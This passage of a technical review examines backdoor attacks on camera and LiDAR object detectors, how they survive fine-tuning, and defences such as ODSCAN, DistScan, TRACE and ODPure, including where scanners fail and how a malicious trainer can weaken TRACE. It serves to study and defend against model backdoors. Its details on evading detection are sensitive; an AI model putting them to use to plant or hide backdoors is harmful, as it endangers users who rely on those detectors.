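The two attacks trained on ordinary photographs of the trigger have some of the best results on film. That suggests the difficulty lies mainly in training on a single artificial pattern and then expecting the detector to recognise its physical version. An attacker who controls training can avoid this by taking the photographs, but so can somebody who only supplies data. (The researchers also used different detectors, triggers and goals, so the table can't settle the matter.)

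### When the user trains the model further

Chan and colleagues tested how fine-tuning affects the four BadDet attacks by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean PASCAL VOC images.

| Goal | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Object disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
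| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC images, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference. But VOC should have been the easier test, because regional misclassification worked on 88.2% of objects with Faster R-CNN when Chan and colleagues poisoned VOC directly. The fall to 18.1% is too large for the change of test images to explain.

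Chan and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the detector has to retain. Generation again depends only on the trigger's appearance, but for misclassification the trigger has to override the features of many other classes, and fine-tuning changes what some of those classes mean. In VOC, "tv" includes computer monitors, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger turned only 5% of the "tv" objects into people, compared with 38% of the cars. This explanation also fits the disappearance result, which involves only the "person" class, because "person" means much the same in both datasets.

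In the T-shirt study, the average success rate on CenterNet fell from 99% to 79% after retraining. Success stayed at 100% in the four videos shot from within 2 metres, but averaged 71% in the other twelve, with a low of 53%. A close, clear view of the shirt was still enough to trigger the backdoor, but the retrained detector found the wearer more often from further away. An attacker who tested the model only at close range would have thought the backdoor had survived intact.

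The BadDet+ tests from January 2026, described earlier, support the same conclusion, since fine-tuning weakened many attacks without removing them. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether DETOUR survives fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning changes the attacker's position in a way that the earlier notation makes clear. Training now happens twice:

$$\theta_1 = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D}_a,\, \mathcal{L}_a,\, \psi_a,\, \theta_0;\ \mathcal{F})$$

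$$\theta_2 = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D}_u,\, \mathcal{L}_u,\, \psi_u,\, \theta_1;\ \mathcal{F}')$$

The attacker chooses everything before the semicolon in the first line. In the second line, the user chooses the data, the loss and the hyperparameters, and the attacker contributes only the starting weights $\theta_1$. The architecture may also change slightly. When Ma and colleagues added two classes, they had to resize the last layer and discard its old weights.

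Fine-tuning after delivery weakens the assumption of full control because the detector in use is $\theta_2$, which the attacker did not produce and often can't test. Before delivery, the attacker could measure the success rate and train again if it was too low. After fine-tuning, they may have to try the trigger in front of the user's camera to find out whether it still works.

But starting weights still matter a great deal, because fine-tuning is usually short and makes small changes. Let $\mathcal{B}(\theta)$ be a loss that is low when the backdoor works, and $g$ the gradient of the user's own loss. One small training step of size $\rho$ changes the backdoor loss roughly as follows:

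$$\mathcal{B}(\theta - \rho\, g) \approx \mathcal{B}(\theta) - \rho\, g \cdot \nabla\mathcal{B}(\theta)$$

The backdoor gets weaker only if the product $g \cdot \nabla\mathcal{B}$ is negative, meaning that the user's training and the backdoor pull the weights in partly opposite directions. If the user's images don't contain the trigger, the loss on them never penalises the backdoor directly, so any damage to it is a side effect of learning something else.

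An everyday trigger could change this, because a user whose own images include correctly annotated people under umbrellas would be training directly against the CIS-BA backdoor without knowing it exists. This may be a disadvantage of natural triggers, but none of these experiments tests it.

### What the threat models leave out

*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) states its physical assumption briefly and explicitly. It attacks detectors that use laser measurements instead of camera images. The attacker supplies poisoned data, has no access to the training and wants to hide a car from the vehicle behind it. The threat model assumes that the attacker can slightly change the driving environment, for example by parking a car on the road and placing objects nearby. It also gives a motive, insurance fraud. These details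 let a reader judge who could carry out the attack and what it would take.

Threat models for camera-based detectors are less complete. Chan and colleagues include fine-tuning and say that the model encounters the trigger in the real world, but they don't say who puts it there. Ma and colleagues require the attack to work at different angles, distances and light levels, and somebody has to wear the shirt that serves as the trigger. Their main threat model leaves out fine-tuning by the user, which they test separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker may not control the trigger's position, but not that somebody has to bring the mug they use as a trigger, and they leave out fine-tuning. *CIS-BA* mentions the need to control the scene only in its closing discussion. Dunnett and colleagues criticise AnywhereDoor for not specifying any practical way to deploy its trigger.

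The clauses of Wang and colleagues' threat model examined earlier cover only the data, the training and the architecture. They don't mention access to the camera or the scene, or further training by the user. This omission matters little for a test that runs before anyone uses the model, since a buyer would want to reject a backdoored detector even if nobody ever managed to show it the trigger. It matters more when estimating the risk from a detector already in use. A strong backdoor in a camera above a locked production line may be harmless if no outsider can get an object into view, while an attacker could try to trigger a much weaker one at a public entrance as many times as they like.

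## What a defender can check when the trainer is not trusted

If the attacker trained the detector, the buyer can't rely on inspecting the training set. The supplier may refuse to hand it over, or may hand over a cleaned copy. With SPONGE and BLINDING, even the annotations used in training are correct. Checking the layers doesn't help when the architecture is unchanged. But the buyer still has the finished model and controls the images that go into it. They can scan the model before using it, screen or clean each image during use, or alter the weights to try to destroy any backdoor.

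Three methods scan finished detectors: ODSCAN (Cheng and colleagues), module inconsistency analysis (Zhang, Liang and Li, 2024, *Towards Robust Object Detection*), and DistScan (Wang and colleagues, whose threat model came up earlier). TRACE (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*) screens images. Several of TRACE's designers also designed SPONGE and BLINDING. ODPure (Zeng and colleagues) cleans images instead of rejecting them.

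| Method | When it runs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| ODSCAN | Before use | The weights and about 20 clean images per class |
| Module inconsistency analysis | Before use | A two-stage detector and the outputs of both stages |
| DistScan | Before use | Candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression (NMS), a small set of clean images, and class counts for the training data |
| TRACE | On every image | Final boxes with confidence scores, and public images of backgrounds and objects |
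| ODPure | On every image | Final boxes with class scores, and an image-restoration model |

A customer of an online detection service sees only the final boxes, so they can use only TRACE and ODPure. DistScan doesn't need the weights, but it does need the thousands of candidate boxes, which a service that hides its weights would normally hide too. Its users therefore probably run the model on their own machines.

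### How TrojAI sets up an inspection

The US intelligence research agency IARPA built its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, around a buyer in this position. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) assume that somebody else develops the model and the buyer has to validate the delivered model. The programme left out methods that search a dataset for poisoned samples, because many organisations get models from vendors or public collections and can see little or none of the training data.

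A testing team at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and partner laboratories trained 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. Research teams wrote the scanners. In each round, they received a set of training models to develop on, while the testing team withheld the models used for scoring.

Each research team sends its scanner to NIST instead of receiving those test models. The team packs the scanner into a container, a single file that holds the program and everything it needs to run. The testers run it on an isolated virtual machine with no network connection and return the scores. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had the models, people might solve some cases by hand, but the programme wanted automatic tools. People could also learn how the backdoors behave by studying inputs and outputs.

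Two rounds dealt with object detection, one with 432 models in August 2022 and a harder one with 486 in February 2023.

The testers had to make sure that scanners found backdoors rather than bad models. A detector that keeps confusing two classes or has a strong adversarial weakness can look backdoored, so they aimed for accurate models that were reasonably robust against adversarial examples, and held back any that missed the accuracy criteria. Even so, false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Honestly trained models also learn bad shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may exploit these much as they would a planted trigger.

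Backdoors are easier for scanners to detect in TrojAI than they would be in a real purchase. The research teams get labelled models made by the same people who made the test models, and the models in a round don't change in response to what the teams submit. A buyer has no labelled examples of the supplier's backdoors, and the supplier can read every published scanner before training starts.

### Reconstructing the trigger

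ODSCAN had the best result in the February 2023 round. It uses trigger inversion, the search for a small pattern that makes the model misbehave, and most of its design is meant to shrink the search described earlier.

ODSCAN starts by pasting random patches on or near objects in clean images and recording which other classes gain in score. After training on poisoned data, only a small change separates the class under attack from the attacker's class, so even a random patch tends to raise the score of the attacker's class. ODSCAN keeps the five most promising pairs of classes.

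For each pair of classes, it then adjusts a polygon-shaped patch until nearby candidate boxes switch from one class to the other. The search targets all of these boxes at first, then after a few steps focuses on the ones that respond. It also treats "background" as a class, so the same search covers hidden objects, such as a person classified as background, and false objects, such as background classified as a person.

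A working patch doesn't prove that a detector is backdoored. Benign detectors have adversarial patches that succeed more than half the time, and the patches that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored models often succeed only 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN's final step therefore also checks the detector's confidence in the boxes that the patch produces.

Methods that scan models for backdoors are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ODSCAN reached 0.926 in the February 2023 round and took about seven minutes per model. The second-best entry reached 0.763.

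Scanners that look for statistical oddities in the weights scored at most 0.694. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models, since a backdoor is easy to hide among the 44 million parameters of a Faster R-CNN. In the 2022 round, ODSCAN placed a close second with 0.951. That round used one dataset and only two architectures, which helps scanners that learn from the weights of known models.

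ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch on or near the object it affects. Scene-level attacks violate this assumption. When Wang and colleagues ran ODSCAN on 216 detectors with such backdoors, it classified all of them as benign, even with 100 optimisation steps instead of 30. SPONGE and BLINDING also do not involve a particular pair of classes for the scanner to find.

The two papers' results are harder to reconcile on BadDet's more local attacks. Cheng and colleagues list BadDet among the attacks their scanner, ODSCAN, handles, and report an AUROC above 0.9 across their experiments. Wang and colleagues measured a mean AUROC of 0.58 for ODSCAN in 18 further settings, which include BadDet's generation, disappearance and regional misclassification attacks. Six of those settings appear to be scene-level attacks on new architectures. Even if ODSCAN did no better than chance on those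 six, its mean on the other 12 would be only about 0.62.

The trigger's pattern may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues say that ODSCAN searches only for patches of a single colour, so it would miss BadDet's chessboard trigger, though ODSCAN's own threat model allows a patch with any pattern. These results come from a rival group's runs of ODSCAN, so they are better evidence of what it misses on scene-level attacks, where its assumptions clearly fail, than of how well it detects local ones.

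### Conflict between the two stages

Zhang, Liang and Li observed that a backdoor often makes the two stages of Faster R-CNN disagree. For example, the first stage may correctly propose a region around a car while the second stage gives the car the wrong class. Their module inconsistency analysis measures this disagreement and uses it to detect backdoors.

The method can't test a YOLO model, which has no separate proposal stage. It also works only if the backdoor affects one stage more than the other. Cheng, Hu and Cheng's background triggers act on the region proposal network, so the outputs of the two stages may differ little.

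In Wang and colleagues' tests on Faster R-CNN, module inconsistency analysis correctly classified 86–89% of models as backdoored or benign in its best settings and 50% in its worst. On COCO, it wrongly flagged two thirds of the benign models in the tests against global misclassification attacks.

Wang and colleagues report that its AUROC on SPONGE is 0.00 on both datasets, and take this as evidence that the signal is unreliable. However, an uninformative signal would give about 0.5. Taken literally, 0.00 means that every backdoored model showed less conflict than every benign one, so the score separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong direction. SPONGE corrupts both stages together, which might make them agree more than usual. An inspector who also treated unusually low conflict as suspicious might have caught these models, though nobody could have relied on that beforehand.

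### Comparing class shares

DistScan checks for a backdoor without searching for a trigger. It is based on the idea that a detector learns from its training data how common each class is. If the training set has many people and few toasters, the detector is more likely to predict "person" for an ambiguous object. Wang and colleagues found that training in a backdoor disturbs this tendency, and that the disturbance is visible on clean images.

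The defender runs the detector on a small set of clean images and collects the candidate boxes before NMS. They discard candidates with a confidence below 0.0005 and calculate the share $p_c$ of the remaining candidates predicted as each class $c$. They then divide each class count for the training data by the total to get the reference share $q_c$.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. It compares each with their average, $m_c = (p_c + q_c)/2$:

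$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{m_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{m_c}$$

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, DistScan flags the model.

Suppose a detector has three classes: person, car and bus. Its candidates on clean images have shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), while the training data had (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The averages are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the first sum is

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.112 - 0.086 + 0 \approx 0.025$$

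The second sum has the same value because the person and car shares are swapped. The divergence is therefore about 0.025 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), on a scale from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. Whether 0.025 is suspicious depends on how far benign detectors of the same kind deviate from their training shares.

A shift in a rare class barely changes the divergence. If a class's share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% and the other classes shrink in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.00009 nats, roughly 300 times less than in the example. DistScan still did fairly well when Wang and colleagues picked the target class at random for each global misclassification model, which must have produced some rare targets on COCO. That attack relabels every object in view, so it may shift the shares a lot whichever class is the target.

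The defender chooses clean images to suit the detector. YOLOv5 learns from whole images, so the defender samples those at random. The second stage of Faster R-CNN learns from individual regions, so the defender crops out single objects, scales them to one size and takes ten per class, for a total of 800 for COCO.

A perfect detector shown ten crops of every class should predict all the classes equally often, which is very different from the training shares. DistScan's comparison probably still works because its confidence limit is only 0.0005. Most of the predictions it counts must therefore have very low confidence, and these can show which classes the detector tends to predict when it has little evidence.

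### DistScan's results

Wang and colleagues tested 288 object detectors, 216 with backdoors and 72 without, and report an average accuracy of 96.99% in telling them apart. Each accuracy below was measured on 18 backdoored and 18 benign models, so guessing would give 50%.

| Attack and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency analysis, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
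| SPONGE, VOC | 100% | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| SPONGE, COCO | 100% | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |
| BLINDING, COCO | 97.2% | 94.4% | 77.8% |
| Global misclassification, VOC | 100% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| Global misclassification, COCO | 91.7% | 100% | 58.3% |

The direction of the shift can also be a clue to what the backdoor does. Attacks with a target class made the detector predict that class more often on clean images, while BadDet's disappearance attack made it predict the hidden class less often. SPONGE and BLINDING shifted many classes at once.

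The 18 further settings added 360 models, all for VOC. They covered BadDet's other three attacks and two more architectures, YOLOv8 and DETR, which doesn't need NMS. DistScan still had the highest AUROC in every new setting, but its mean was 0.87, compared with 0.97 in the main experiment. At 0.87, a benign model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 13% of pairs. A buyer who expects an AUROC of 0.97 on an unknown attack would be too optimistic.

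The accuracy figures also depend on thresholds that no buyer could have chosen. For each method, Wang and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. They seem to have chosen it separately for each attack. That would explain why, on COCO with YOLOv5, DistScan wrongly flagged one of the 18 benign models in the BLINDING test but none in the other two, even though all three tests apparently used the same benign models. A buyer doesn't know which attack to expect and has to use one threshold for all of them.

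They also tested a threshold derived from benign models only. This is much closer to a real inspection, but it requires several benign detectors of the same kind, and a buyer usually doesn't have even one.

Zero false alarms among 18 benign models is limited evidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is low. A scanner with a true rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. The false-alarm rate matters a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 94% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the benign ones. It would flag about 59 models, of which only 9 or 10 would have a backdoor.

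DistScan's accuracy also depends on other settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the confidence threshold from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using whole images instead of crops cut it to between 68.5% and 77.8%, depending on how the researchers chose the images. YOLOv5 was much less sensitive. A user who applies DistScan to an unfamiliar two-stage detector may therefore have to find new settings, again without knowing which models are backdoored.

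The pool also leaves out weak backdoors, because Wang and colleagues kept only detectors that failed almost completely under attack. An attacker who only needs to hide half the pedestrians might cause a smaller shift. The main experiments also don't include an attacker who knows about DistScan and trains the detector to pass it, though someone with full control of training could try this.

### Whose class counts?

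The class counts may come from the supplier under suspicion, who could falsify them. In the three-class example, if the documentation gave the training shares as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), they would match the detector's predictions and the divergence would be zero.

The supplier doesn't even have to lie. If the counts come from the annotations used in training, they already include the attacker's false labels. Suppose the attacker relabels every object in 30% of the images as a person. If those images are typical of the dataset, the shares change from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.51, 0.35, 0.14). Against this reference, the same detector has a divergence of less than 0.004 nats instead of 0.025. An honest count of poisoned annotations can thus hide most of the signal. (With SPONGE and BLINDING this can't happen, because they leave the annotations alone.)

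Anyone can count the classes in a public dataset such as COCO, but a buyer still has to trust the statement by the model's publisher that it trained the model only on COCO.

An honest supplier could also fail the test. Trainers sometimes show a detector rare classes more often, or give them more weight in the loss, to help it learn them. Even without a backdoor, this might shift the detector's predictions away from the original class counts. Wang and colleagues report that the benign baseline stayed stable across architectures and training settings, but the benign models in their main pool differed only in learning rate, batch size and random seed.

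### Screening images during use

A user who screens images needs only the detector's output from the supplier. TRACE tests each incoming image by altering it in two ways and measuring how the confidence scores change.

To find triggers that create false objects, TRACE faintly blends the image with a series of unrelated backgrounds. A detector relies partly on context, so its confidence in a real car changes when a volcano is blended into the road scene. Its confidence in an object produced by a trigger hardly changes, because training tied the trigger directly to the class. But its confidence is just as stable for some real objects, such as stop signs, which all look alike and are recognised almost anywhere. TRACE therefore compares objects with very stable confidence to reference pictures of their class and no longer flags those that match.

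Triggers that hide objects leave no box to observe. To detect them, TRACE pastes a stop sign, which detectors recognize consistently, into the image at many positions. On a clean image, the detector finds the sign at every position. Near a trigger, its confidence in the sign drops sharply, then recovers when the sign covers the trigger completely. Hidden objects may also reappear when the trigger is covered.

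TRACE combines the two tests in one score:

$$S = \sigma(V_{\text{paste}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}})$$

Here $V_{\text{paste}}$ is the variance in the detector's reaction to the pasted signs, and $V_{\text{background}}$ is the variance in confidence for the most stable suspicious object as the background changes. The function $\sigma$ maps each variance to the range from 0 to 1. A high score suggests a trigger. A defender who cannot choose a threshold can use zero, which flags the image whenever $V_{\text{paste}}$ is larger than $V_{\text{background}}$.

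Zhang and colleagues tested TRACE on seven attacks across COCO, VOC and a set of traffic signs. Its average AUROC for telling triggered images from clean ones was between 0.82 and 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. Detector Cleanse, the version of STRIP that BadDet adapted to detectors, scored 0.63 to 0.66. TRACE also worked against scene-level attacks, with an AUROC of 0.97 for BLINDING on COCO with YOLOv5. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.75 when the triggers were combinations of ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella. This may be because ordinary objects depend on context in a way that an artificial patch doesn't.

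Screening is slow because the recommended settings, 30 backgrounds and 50 rounds of pasted signs, require about 80 extra runs of the detector per image. YOLOv5 took 5.1 milliseconds per run on a fast graphics card in the SPONGE tests, so 80 runs in sequence would add roughly 0.4 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for photographs uploaded to a website, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels more than five metres in that time.

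A screener that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images would raise 90 false alarms a minute on a camera taking 30 frames a second. The operator would probably have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

Unlike the DistScan paper's main experiments, the TRACE study includes an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker controls the training and adds a loss term that makes the detector react to TRACE's changes in the same way whether or not the trigger is there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TRACE resists the attack, since the backdoor gets weaker as this term gets stronger. The attack success rate fell from between 89% and 98% at the weakest setting to between 58% and 73% at the strongest, depending on the attacker's goal. TRACE's AUROC also fell, to about 0.6 at the strongest setting.

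At an intermediate setting, the disappearance attack still hid 75% of its targets, and TRACE's AUROC was 0.58, little better than guessing. Adding this loss term requires control of training, so TRACE's published resistance applies much better to attackers who can only poison data than to a malicious trainer.

### Cleaning images instead of rejecting them

A driver-assistance system can't throw away suspicious frames, because it still has to detect what is on the road. Zeng and colleagues designed ODPure for this situation. It treats every image as if it might contain a trigger, and returns usable detections whether or not it does.

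ODPure makes many damaged copies of the image, using effects such as noise, blur and artificial snow at several strengths. A diffusion model, a type of image generator that can restore damaged pictures, then repairs each copy. The detector runs on every copy, and ODPure groups the resulting boxes and takes a vote. The detector tends to find real objects consistently across the copies, while the trigger works in only some of them, so the vote should remove its effects.

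Using one damaged copy of an image isn't enough to stop the attack. In one disappearance attack on a YOLO model, blurring the image reduced the mAP@0.5 from 78.3 to 42.8 and left the attack success rate at 34.5%. Repairing the blurred image raised the mAP to 51.5, but the attack still worked 30% of the time. The full method, ODPure, did much better against a misclassification attack on COCO. The trigger had cut the mAP to 0.4, and ODPure raised it to 52.0 and lowered the attack success rate to 1.5%.

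Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker mainly works by poisoning data, and that the trigger is a fragile artificial pattern that a diffusion model won't restore. But the mug in DETOUR and the shirt in the T-shirt attack are ordinary objects, and a good restoration model should restore them too. A malicious trainer can also expose the detector to blurred and noisy triggers, which attackers already have reason to do if they want a backdoor to work outdoors. The trigger might then survive in enough copies to win the vote. The example above, which uses a chessboard pattern, doesn't test either possibility.

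ODPure presumably needs a lot of computing power too, since it runs each frame through a diffusion model several times. That is a serious drawback for driving, its intended use.

### Altering the weights

The buyer can also try to remove a backdoor without first checking for one, usually by training the model further on clean data. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI could reduce the threat, but a defender couldn't be sure that the model was clean afterwards. In the tests on BadDet+ described earlier, fine-tuning on up to 100 images left many backdoors working.

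Removal also reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat, so if the model never had a backdoor, the buyer has only made it worse. Scanning first avoids this when the scanner correctly finds no backdoor, but if it misses one, the buyer may skip the fine-tuning that might have weakened it.

Whether a buyer fine-tunes before or after running DistScan also matters, because fine-tuning on new images changes which classes the detector tends to predict. After fine-tuning, even a benign model may no longer match the class counts from its original training.
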